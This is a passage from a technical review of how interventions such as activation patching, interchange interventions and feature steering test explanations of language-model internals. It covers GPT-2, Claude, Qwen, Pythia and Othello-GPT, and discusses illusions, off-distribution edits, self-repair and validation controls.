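So the last token can look more than four times as important as the middle tokens, or less important. The earlier researchers had also restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that corrupting prompts with noise puts the network off-distribution, and found some evidence of this in GPT-2 Small. On clean prompts about John and Mary, the name-mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. On noised prompts, the two names received 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference when a name had been replaced, but only about half of it when noise had been added.

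Measuring probability can also miss a component that makes the right answer less likely. Head 11.10, for example, lowered the probability of the right name by 2.2 percentage points, which was below the detection threshold of 2.7. The name had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no head could have lowered it by more than 3 points. The logit difference has no such floor, and it did detect the head.

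Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens and measuring the logit difference. Their results support this advice, but they had no independent record of which components GPT-2 uses. For the John and Mary task, they compared their findings with a circuit that other researchers had found largely by patching. Their recommended combination also missed two of the three name movers when they changed the second "John", while almost every method found all three when they changed the earlier names.

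Practice still varies. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of how models combine several facts, adds Gaussian noise and measures probability.

### Writing the hypothesis as a causal model

A successful patch shows that an activation matters, but not what it represents. Causal abstraction addresses this by making the researcher predict the exact output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network first computes $x+y$, stores the result at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. The researcher writes this as a small causal model with an intermediate variable:

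$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = S + z.$$

For the input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. Putting that 9 into the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activation at $L$ from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3) should also produce 12. In general, it predicts

$$N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

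for all inputs $a$ and $a'$, where $N$ is the network, $C$ is the causal model and the arrow marks a value taken from the run on $a'$. Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention.

An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that $L$ already holds the complete sum. The network would output 12 if $L$ stored $x+y$, but also if it stored $x+z$ or $y+z$, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Swapping from (7, 5, 4) would distinguish these three hypotheses, which predict 15, 13 and 10 respectively. Kadu and colleagues showed in general that interventions distinguish hypotheses only where their predictions differ.

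Real networks rarely match a simple causal model on every swap. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same output. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used this measure to test hypotheses about Alpaca, a language model that follows instructions.

The score depends heavily on which swaps the researcher includes. If the hypothesis predicts no change for 80% of them, a location that the network ignores will score 80%. Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem in their maps of success rates by counting only swaps that changed the output.

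Severe swaps are also harder to predict than mild ones. Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the compressed version responded to swaps like the original. With one compression method, the two versions agreed in 98% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 56% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee provides confidence intervals for such scores and points out that a precise score doesn't establish that the causal model is correct.

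Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to BERT. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using artificial sentences about things such as bakers and bread. The rules that generated the correct labels compare matching phrases and then combine the results. They hypothesized that BERT does the same.

The researchers made a million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples and ran the swaps at many locations in the network. For almost every step in the rules, they found a location where every swap within a sizeable subset of the examples matched the rules' prediction. An LSTM, an older type of network, had much smaller subsets and got 46% of its test answers right, compared with 88% for BERT. Choosing the best location and the largest subset after running the swaps makes a match more likely, but the researchers did the same for the LSTM,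 so this alone doesn't explain the difference. Probes could recover the comparison of two phrases from nearly every location the researchers tried, while swaps worked in only a few.

### Where the expected answer comes from

The prediction that the network will output 12 after part of its calculation is replaced depends on the hypothesis about the order in which it adds. Arithmetic determines only that the original sum, 1 + 2 + 3, is 6. A network that added $y$ and $z$ first could get every sum right and still fail the test, so a failure would count against the hypothesis, not the network's ability to add.

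The main difference from the weather experiments is that the reference response in an interchange intervention comes from the researcher. An emulator that cools the land because the sea has warmed is wrong, whatever anyone assumed about its inner workings. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a later paper on the method, notes that the causal model's response to a swap is known ahead of time because the causal model is fully known, while the network's response is not. The reference response in the BERT experiment also comes from the researcher. The experiment's rules determine the right label for each pair of sentences, but a network could reach the same labels by other steps.

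A match is still informative if the prediction is specific enough, because few other hypotheses would produce the same answer, although a different causal model or location may sometimes score just as well. A mismatch is harder to interpret. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested whether one token's activation in a multimodal model, which processes images as well as text, holds the intermediate result of a two-step problem. In one example, the original problem had an intermediate result of 2, and the second step added 3. The replacement activation came from a problem with an intermediate result of 12 and a final answer of 11. Transferring the intermediate result should therefore give 15, while copying the final answer would give 11.

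The swaps changed the answer in only 13 of 384 trials, and the changes did not support the hypothesis. The model may not store the intermediate result in that form, or it may store the result at several tokens, as in the OR gate, so that replacing one copy has little effect.

### Changing a concept inside Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made predictions of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have derived the answer by first identifying the state as Texas, or used a memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin.

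To form a hypothesis, the researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for Claude's feed-forward layers, with 30 million features, and traced which features activated which others. They found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. This trace describes the substitute, which may not work the way Claude does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a smaller test model, the best such substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts.

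The researchers therefore intervened in Claude itself, suppressing the Texas features and activating California features they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude then answered "Sacramento". They had labelled the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the result.

This prediction depends partly on the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, and partly on the researchers' hypothesis that the edit changes the state to California and changes nothing else. Sacramento is also the answer to the Oakland prompt, so it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether the inserted features represent the state or directly promote the word "Sacramento".

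Another experiment separates these possibilities better. The researchers gave Claude prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small", and replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, so the features can't simply have carried over an English answer. But the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. Values that strong don't come from an ordinary run, so the network may be responding off-distribution.

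The clearest success rate comes from an experiment on rhyming poetry. Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers inferred that Claude chooses a rhyme in advance and writes towards it. They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, Claude had originally followed "There once was a bot named Claude" with "Whose responses were never flawed". With the "green" features activated, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green".

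This figure is more useful than the hand-picked examples because it comes from a random sample, and the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The result shows that these features can control how a line ends, and often the wording that leads up to it. It is weaker evidence that Claude normally plans this way, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

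*Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using ordinary activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "dark" or "night". Copying the activation at that last word from the "night" run into the "dark" run made the model end its next line with "light". The effect reached 0.74 in the largest model. Patching the line break had no clear effect at any model size.

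The two studies may disagree because the models differ, but the direction of copying could also matter. When the researchers patched only the line break, the original word "dark" was still in the prompt, and the model could attend to it later. If either the line break or the word is enough to determine the rhyme, corrupting only one of them does not change the rhyme.

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers tried a swap that doesn't require choosing a strength. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derived a direction for each word in the vocabulary by averaging, over a thousand prompts, the gradient of the model's later outputs with respect to an activation. They then exchanged the amounts of two words in the activation:

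$$h = a\,u + b\,v + r \quad\longrightarrow\quad h' = b\,u + a\,v + r,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two directions, $a$ and $b$ are their amounts and $r$ is everything else. Exchanging "spider" and "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6, according to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. The word "ant" was neither the old answer nor the new one, so the edit did not simply insert the output.

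Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, considers a simpler explanation for such results. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might arrive at Paris by combining a general direction for French things with one for capital cities, without ever identifying France as a separate step. Inserting another country's direction would then work only because it resembles the direction for that country's capital.

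If the simpler explanation is right, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should be about equally effective. In the middle layers of Claude, swapping the countries worked considerably better, which is good evidence for a separate intermediate step. But when Nanda's team repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts, so the simpler explanation may still apply to those.

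## How a successful activation intervention can mislead

In the country swaps in Qwen 3.6 27B, an edit can succeed without confirming the explanation that motivated it. Since 2023, researchers have found several other ways an intervention can give the expected answer for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works.

### A pathway that only the patch activates

Ordinary patching replaces a whole activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a direction within the activation that carries one variable. It adjusts the direction until patching along it produces the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. For a direction $v$ of length 1, a source activation $s$ and a base activation $b$, the patched activation is

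$$b' = b + (v\cdot s - v\cdot b)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a successful activation intervention can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. $h_1$ equals the input but doesn't affect the output. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is always 0, so only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

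We now patch from a run with $x=1$ into a run with $x=0$. The source is (1, 0, 1) and the base is (0, 0, 0).

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_2$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |

The diagonal patch works perfectly, even though it leaves $h_3$ unchanged. It reads the difference between the two inputs from $h_1$ and adds half of it to $h_2$, so that $h_2$, which previously had no effect, now changes the output.

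Makelov and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about John and Mary. The model keeps track of which name came first, and they used DAS to look for a direction that carries this information. They searched the 3,072 hidden neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Those neurons produce only 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on later computation. For comparison, they also searched the running vector after layer 8.

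The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Hidden neurons | Running vector |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the hidden neurons gets most of its effect from disconnected activity, which nothing else in the model uses, and patching the whole layer has no such effect. (In the running vector, "disconnected" means the part that doesn't affect where three name-mover heads attend.) Overfitting doesn't explain this, because the researchers tested the direction on new names and sentence templates. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A working direction is therefore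 weak evidence that the layer learned anything about the names.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test would also reject correct explanations. In the small network, raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the correct direction, $h_3$, has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output by 0.2 instead of 1.

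This figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch recovers the whole effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that rescaling would strengthen their point, but it would weaken it. The diagonal also recovers its whole effect after rescaling, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. So the test can't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in this network, and the objection has some merit. The test is much more informative for GPT-2's layer, which has 768 outputs.

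They also object to the experiments. The direction in GPT-2's hidden neurons flipped only 4.2% of the answers, while DAS had reached about 85% on a reasoning task in Alpaca, so they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing a single answer, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, and three components as strong as this one would reliably change the answer. Both points are reasonable, but a researcher who counted only flipped answers as success would not have been misled here.

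Makelov and colleagues also used such directions to change facts in GPT-2 XL. The criticism is stronger here because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction might only make the model return the other fact's answer.

The remaining disagreement is partly about words. The layer might contain two copies of the signal that normally cancel, in which case the patch separates them and reveals something real. Makelov and colleagues accept that their small network can be described this way. They consider it unlikely in GPT-2, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would need such a cancelling pair. This argument and the random-weights result together make a fairly good case for calling the direction an illusion. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) still describes the claim as contested.

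### Activations that no ordinary input produces

The patched activation (0.5, 0.5, 0) is off-distribution because $h_2$ is 0 for every input to the small network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions routinely produce such activations. This can happen even when every copied value is natural. Suppose the natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

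Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with natural ones for three methods: adding the average difference between two categories, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. With each method, the edited activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural variation would explain. Other experiments probably produce larger differences. For example, Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

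An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but it might switch on a unit that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small example with two categories, A and B, each with two typical activations, and three units that fire above a threshold. If any unit fires, the network answers A. Adding the average difference between the categories to the B activations makes the network answer A for both, so the intervention appears completely successful. But in one case, the only unit that fires is one that never fires for natural examples of either category.

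An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a context value and a third category, C. The edited activation gives A when the context is below 0.75 but C when it is between 0.75 and 1, although a context in that range would not normally lead to C. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten categories, they compared DAS trained on behaviour alone with DAS trained on the penalty alone. Both exceeded 99% accuracy, but a measure of divergence was 0.032 with behaviour alone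 and 0.007 with the penalty alone. The directions learned with the penalty also worked better on groups of categories left out of training. Across these runs, larger divergence was associated with worse transfer ($R^2 = 0.73$). Grant and colleagues caution that staying close to natural activations reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

### Later layers that appear to repair the damage

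The backup heads that partly replace a disabled head are one example of a wider pattern of compensation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

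$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement adds nothing, the change in direct effect, $\Delta$DE, is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

Researchers tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text and found that, for many attention heads, later components partly made up for the head's removal. They saw the same effect in other models. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

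Part of the compensation needs no other component to respond. Before converting the running vector to logits, the model divides it by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

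Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair. They attribute some of the rest to neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components wrote.

In October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues proposed that much of this apparent compensation is not a response to damage. For example, component A might add 3 to the right answer's score, while component B reads A's output and subtracts a third of it, so that together they add 2. Without A, B has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3. B seems to have compensated for the loss of A, but it is following the same rule as before.

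To test this, they changed the removed signal gradually. Their task was to judge statements true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. Let $a$ be a neuron's normal activation, $m$ the midpoint between its values for the two statements, and $v$ the value that the experimenter imposes. The dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{v-m}{a-m},$$

so $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron alone, $\lambda = 0$ removes the difference between true and false, and $\lambda = -1$ gives it the partner's value. If a later component merely follows a fixed rule, its contribution should change in a straight line,

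$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants. A component that switches on only after damage should stay level and then jump.

In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. These neurons could influence 81 later directions, and for 68 of them the slope of response against dose was reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that those directions oppose the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses, with $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91.

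This is good evidence for standing opposition in this task, although intermediate doses test linearity only weakly, and the response levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$. Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false answers in these four models, but in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the John and Mary task also followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal. A "backup" head that seems to help after a removal may therefore push against the answer in ordinary runs.

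The dose scale also shows why standard removals are hard to compare. Setting a neuron to zero reverses the signal ($\lambda = -1$) if its values for the two statements are 2 and 0, but pushes the neuron far outside its natural range ($\lambda = -5$) if they are 6 and 4.

### Editing a fact where the model may not store it

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a fact by changing the fact there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a fact appears to be stored is also the place where it can be changed. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact with the noise-and-restore method that earlier researchers had applied to GPT-2 XL. Then they replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one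 layer's feed-forward weights.

The size of a layer's restoring effect did little to predict how well editing that layer worked, although it should predict this if editing works best where the fact is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between restoring effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoring effect raised this only to 94.8%.

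The result partly reflects how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for anything else to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failures at the last layer. But the finding also held for other editing methods, models and measures of success. The researchers also designed an editing task that closely matched the locating method, with a noised prompt and the true answer as the target. In that task, the restoring effect did predict success, but choosing a good fixed layer still worked better.

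Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the hidden neurons. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit can thus create a new route to the false answer in a layer that never stored the true one. Such an edit is still useful for changing the model's output, but its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

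### Many explanations for one network

Even an intervention that avoids all these problems may support several incompatible explanations. The XOR function returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The two methods have different intermediate steps, so interchange interventions ought to distinguish them.

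In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. They also found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

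Many of the 85 parts may differ by only a connection or two, in which case the totals exaggerate the number of distinct explanations. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are the more serious result. The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network, though it fell when the network had to compute several functions at once. Language models compute a great many functions at once, which might help, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to find out.

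Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. This defence is weaker for claims about learned causal structure, because the explanations differ on what the intermediate steps are.

The problem becomes extreme if the researcher may transform the activations freely before swapping parts of them, instead of only rotating them as in DAS. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that with an unrestricted reversible transformation, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that each layer's activation still identifies the input exactly, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. The transformation can then rearrange the activations so that each swap lands on one that gives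 the answer the algorithm predicts, which means that the transformation in effect solves the task itself.

Experiments with Pythia language models confirmed this on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Flexible transformations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on new examples, even in models with random weights. Linear transformations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, so in this experiment they did reflect what training had added. Flexible transformations didn't fit every algorithm, though. In a simpler task, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to a transformation with too little capacity.

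Restricting the analysis to linear transformations avoids the general result, but it assumes that models store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The restriction looks sensible for now, but linear methods could miss a variable stored non-linearly.

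### Tests that need no reference response

Without an independent statement of what an edit should do, researchers can still check for particular failures.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answers stay the same | Side effects, including those of off-distribution edits | Side effects in untested contexts |
| The edit works on unseen prompts | Overfitting to a few examples | The subspace illusion and overly flexible transformations |
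| Random directions have less effect | Effects that any push of that size would have | Illusions that come from searching for an effect |
| The same search fails with random weights | Overly flexible methods, and directions that need no training | Wrong explanations that depend on trained weights |
| The output changes steadily with the dose | Sudden changes outside the natural range, and standing opposition that looks like repair | The subspace illusion |
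| Different methods agree | Mismatches between locating and editing, and effects specific to one method | Errors that the methods share |
| The edit does better than a prompt | Edits with little practical value | Whether the explanation is right |

Hase and colleagues describe a way to measure whether an edit stays confined to its target. If an edit changes where the model places Paris, paraphrased questions about Paris should get the new answer, while answers about Marseille should stay the same. A high score on both tests makes a broad disruption unlikely. Off-distribution edits remain a risk because the damage may appear only in a context that nobody tried, as in the example with the third category.

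Random-direction controls are useful when the researcher chose the direction for some other reason, such as a feature's label. They are much too easy to pass for DAS, which searches for the direction with the largest effect. A fairer control repeats the whole search in a network with random weights. This control showed that the successful interventions on the direction in GPT-2's hidden neurons and with the flexible transformations in Pythia were misleading evidence of learned structure.

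A smooth dose-response curve is better evidence against thresholds and sudden failures than against a dormant pathway. Even the small network at the start of this section has a smooth curve. Moving a fraction $t$ of the way along the diagonal gives (0.5$t$, 0.5$t$, 0) and an output of exactly $t$.

Agreement between methods is more persuasive when they start from different information. Makelov and colleagues found their direction in GPT-2's running vector with DAS, which uses only the model's answers. They also calculated the direction to which the name-mover heads' attention is most sensitive. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along either one changed the answers, and so did patching the whole vector. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than the success of DAS alone.

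None of these tests can choose between explanations that fit every intervention tried, as several did in the XOR network.

Comparing an edit with a plain prompt tests how useful the edit is for controlling a model. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models towards a chosen concept, found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. If prompting for a concept works better than amplifying its supposed feature, the feature is not much use for control. The feature might still represent the concept, and a good prompt can steer a model without revealing anything about its activations.

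Poor steering can also come from choosing the wrong features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label sparse autoencoder features. On the same benchmark, steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. Part of the earlier gap therefore came from how researchers had chosen and labelled the features.

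## Language-model interventions in games and other environments with known state

The rules of some games, including Othello, provide the reference response that ordinary text usually lacks. Whether a move is legal depends only on where the discs are and whose turn it is, so the rules determine the legal moves even on a board that no game could reach.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose it is Black's turn, and four neighbouring squares in a row are empty, white, white and black. The table lists various edits to these squares and shows whether the row then allows Black to play on the first square.

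| Edit | Row after the edit | Can Black play on the first square? |
|---|---|---|
| None | empty, white, white, black | Yes |
| Second square turns black | empty, black, white, black | No |
| Third square turns black | empty, white, black, black | Yes |
| Third square becomes empty | empty, white, empty, black | No |

The last row removes a disc, which players never do in Othello, but its answer is as definite as the others. The third row is a useful control because the board changes but the answer for this square should stay the same.

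### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where players can put a disc (the four central squares start out filled). The model has eight layers, with 512 numbers in each activation, and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. A version trained without games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

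Checking only the network's top prediction slightly overstates how well it predicts legal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during the game, to about 7% by move 58.

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represents the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% at layer 7, compared with 26% on an untrained network.

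They then used this probe to edit the board. Let $p(x)$ be the probe's reading of activation $x$, $B'$ the board they wanted it to read, and $\mathcal{L}$ the mismatch between the two. They repeatedly applied

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. This is ordinary gradient descent, except that it adjusts the activation and leaves the network's weights alone. They edited the activation at the latest move, starting at layer 4 and repeating the edit in every later layer. In an example they examined, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour, and the new colour persisted only after further edits. The list of moves still implied the original board, and later layers could still read information derived from it.

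If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's top $N$ predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't.

| Edited boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

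Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, because it includes an illegal move and leaves out a legal one, so an average of 0.12 errors per board means about 6 wrong moves per 100 boards. The result for unreachable boards is especially strong evidence, because the model could not have taken the answers from a memorized game.

The score uses only part of the reference response. The training games choose among the legal moves at random, so each should have probability $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of legal moves. If a newly legal move should have a probability of 10% and the edit raises it only to 3%, the edit can still get a perfect score. Comparing the full probabilities would test the size of the response as well as its direction.

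### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong variable. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Let $m$ be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

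$$c = m\,t.$$

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product in all four cases. The probe can therefore fail to read the colour even if the network stores $m$ and $t$ perfectly. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of colour, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

This made the edit much simpler. To change a square, they added the probe's direction for the square's new state to the activation in each layer, without gradient descent.

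| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both methods changed a disc's owner about equally well. The success of the original edit was therefore not evidence that a simpler description existed. A nonlinear probe can compute the colour from $m$ and $t$, so an edit using its gradient can still change the right information.

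Even the 192 linear directions (64 squares with three states each) may not be the simplest description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state. It converts the activation into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination by

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{T} B f_c.$$

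This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters, and the ordinary linear directions can be recovered from it. Edits based on it produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But the researchers tried every combination of ten edit strengths for each board, which would be 1,000 combinations for three squares. If they kept the best one, as their description suggests, that made a low error much easier to reach. Edits along the ordinary directions also worked, so the evidence for the shared structure comes mainly from the compact probe's accuracy, not the interventions.

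### Local rules that build and read the board

Othello-GPT has to compute each board from the whole list of moves in a few steps. It can't update the board after each move, as a person following the game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

OthelloGPT seems to track the board with many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in one of the first layers. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies to only one part of the board. It is also sometimes wrong, because it doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so other neurons have to correct it.

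Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from at most four successive questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a particular move legal.

To check that the neurons matter, the researchers chose, for each square, two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They set the neurons for the first pattern to zero and measured the move's probability on boards with only the first pattern and on boards with only the second.

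| Effect on the move's probability | Boards with the first pattern | Boards with the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 5.7 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

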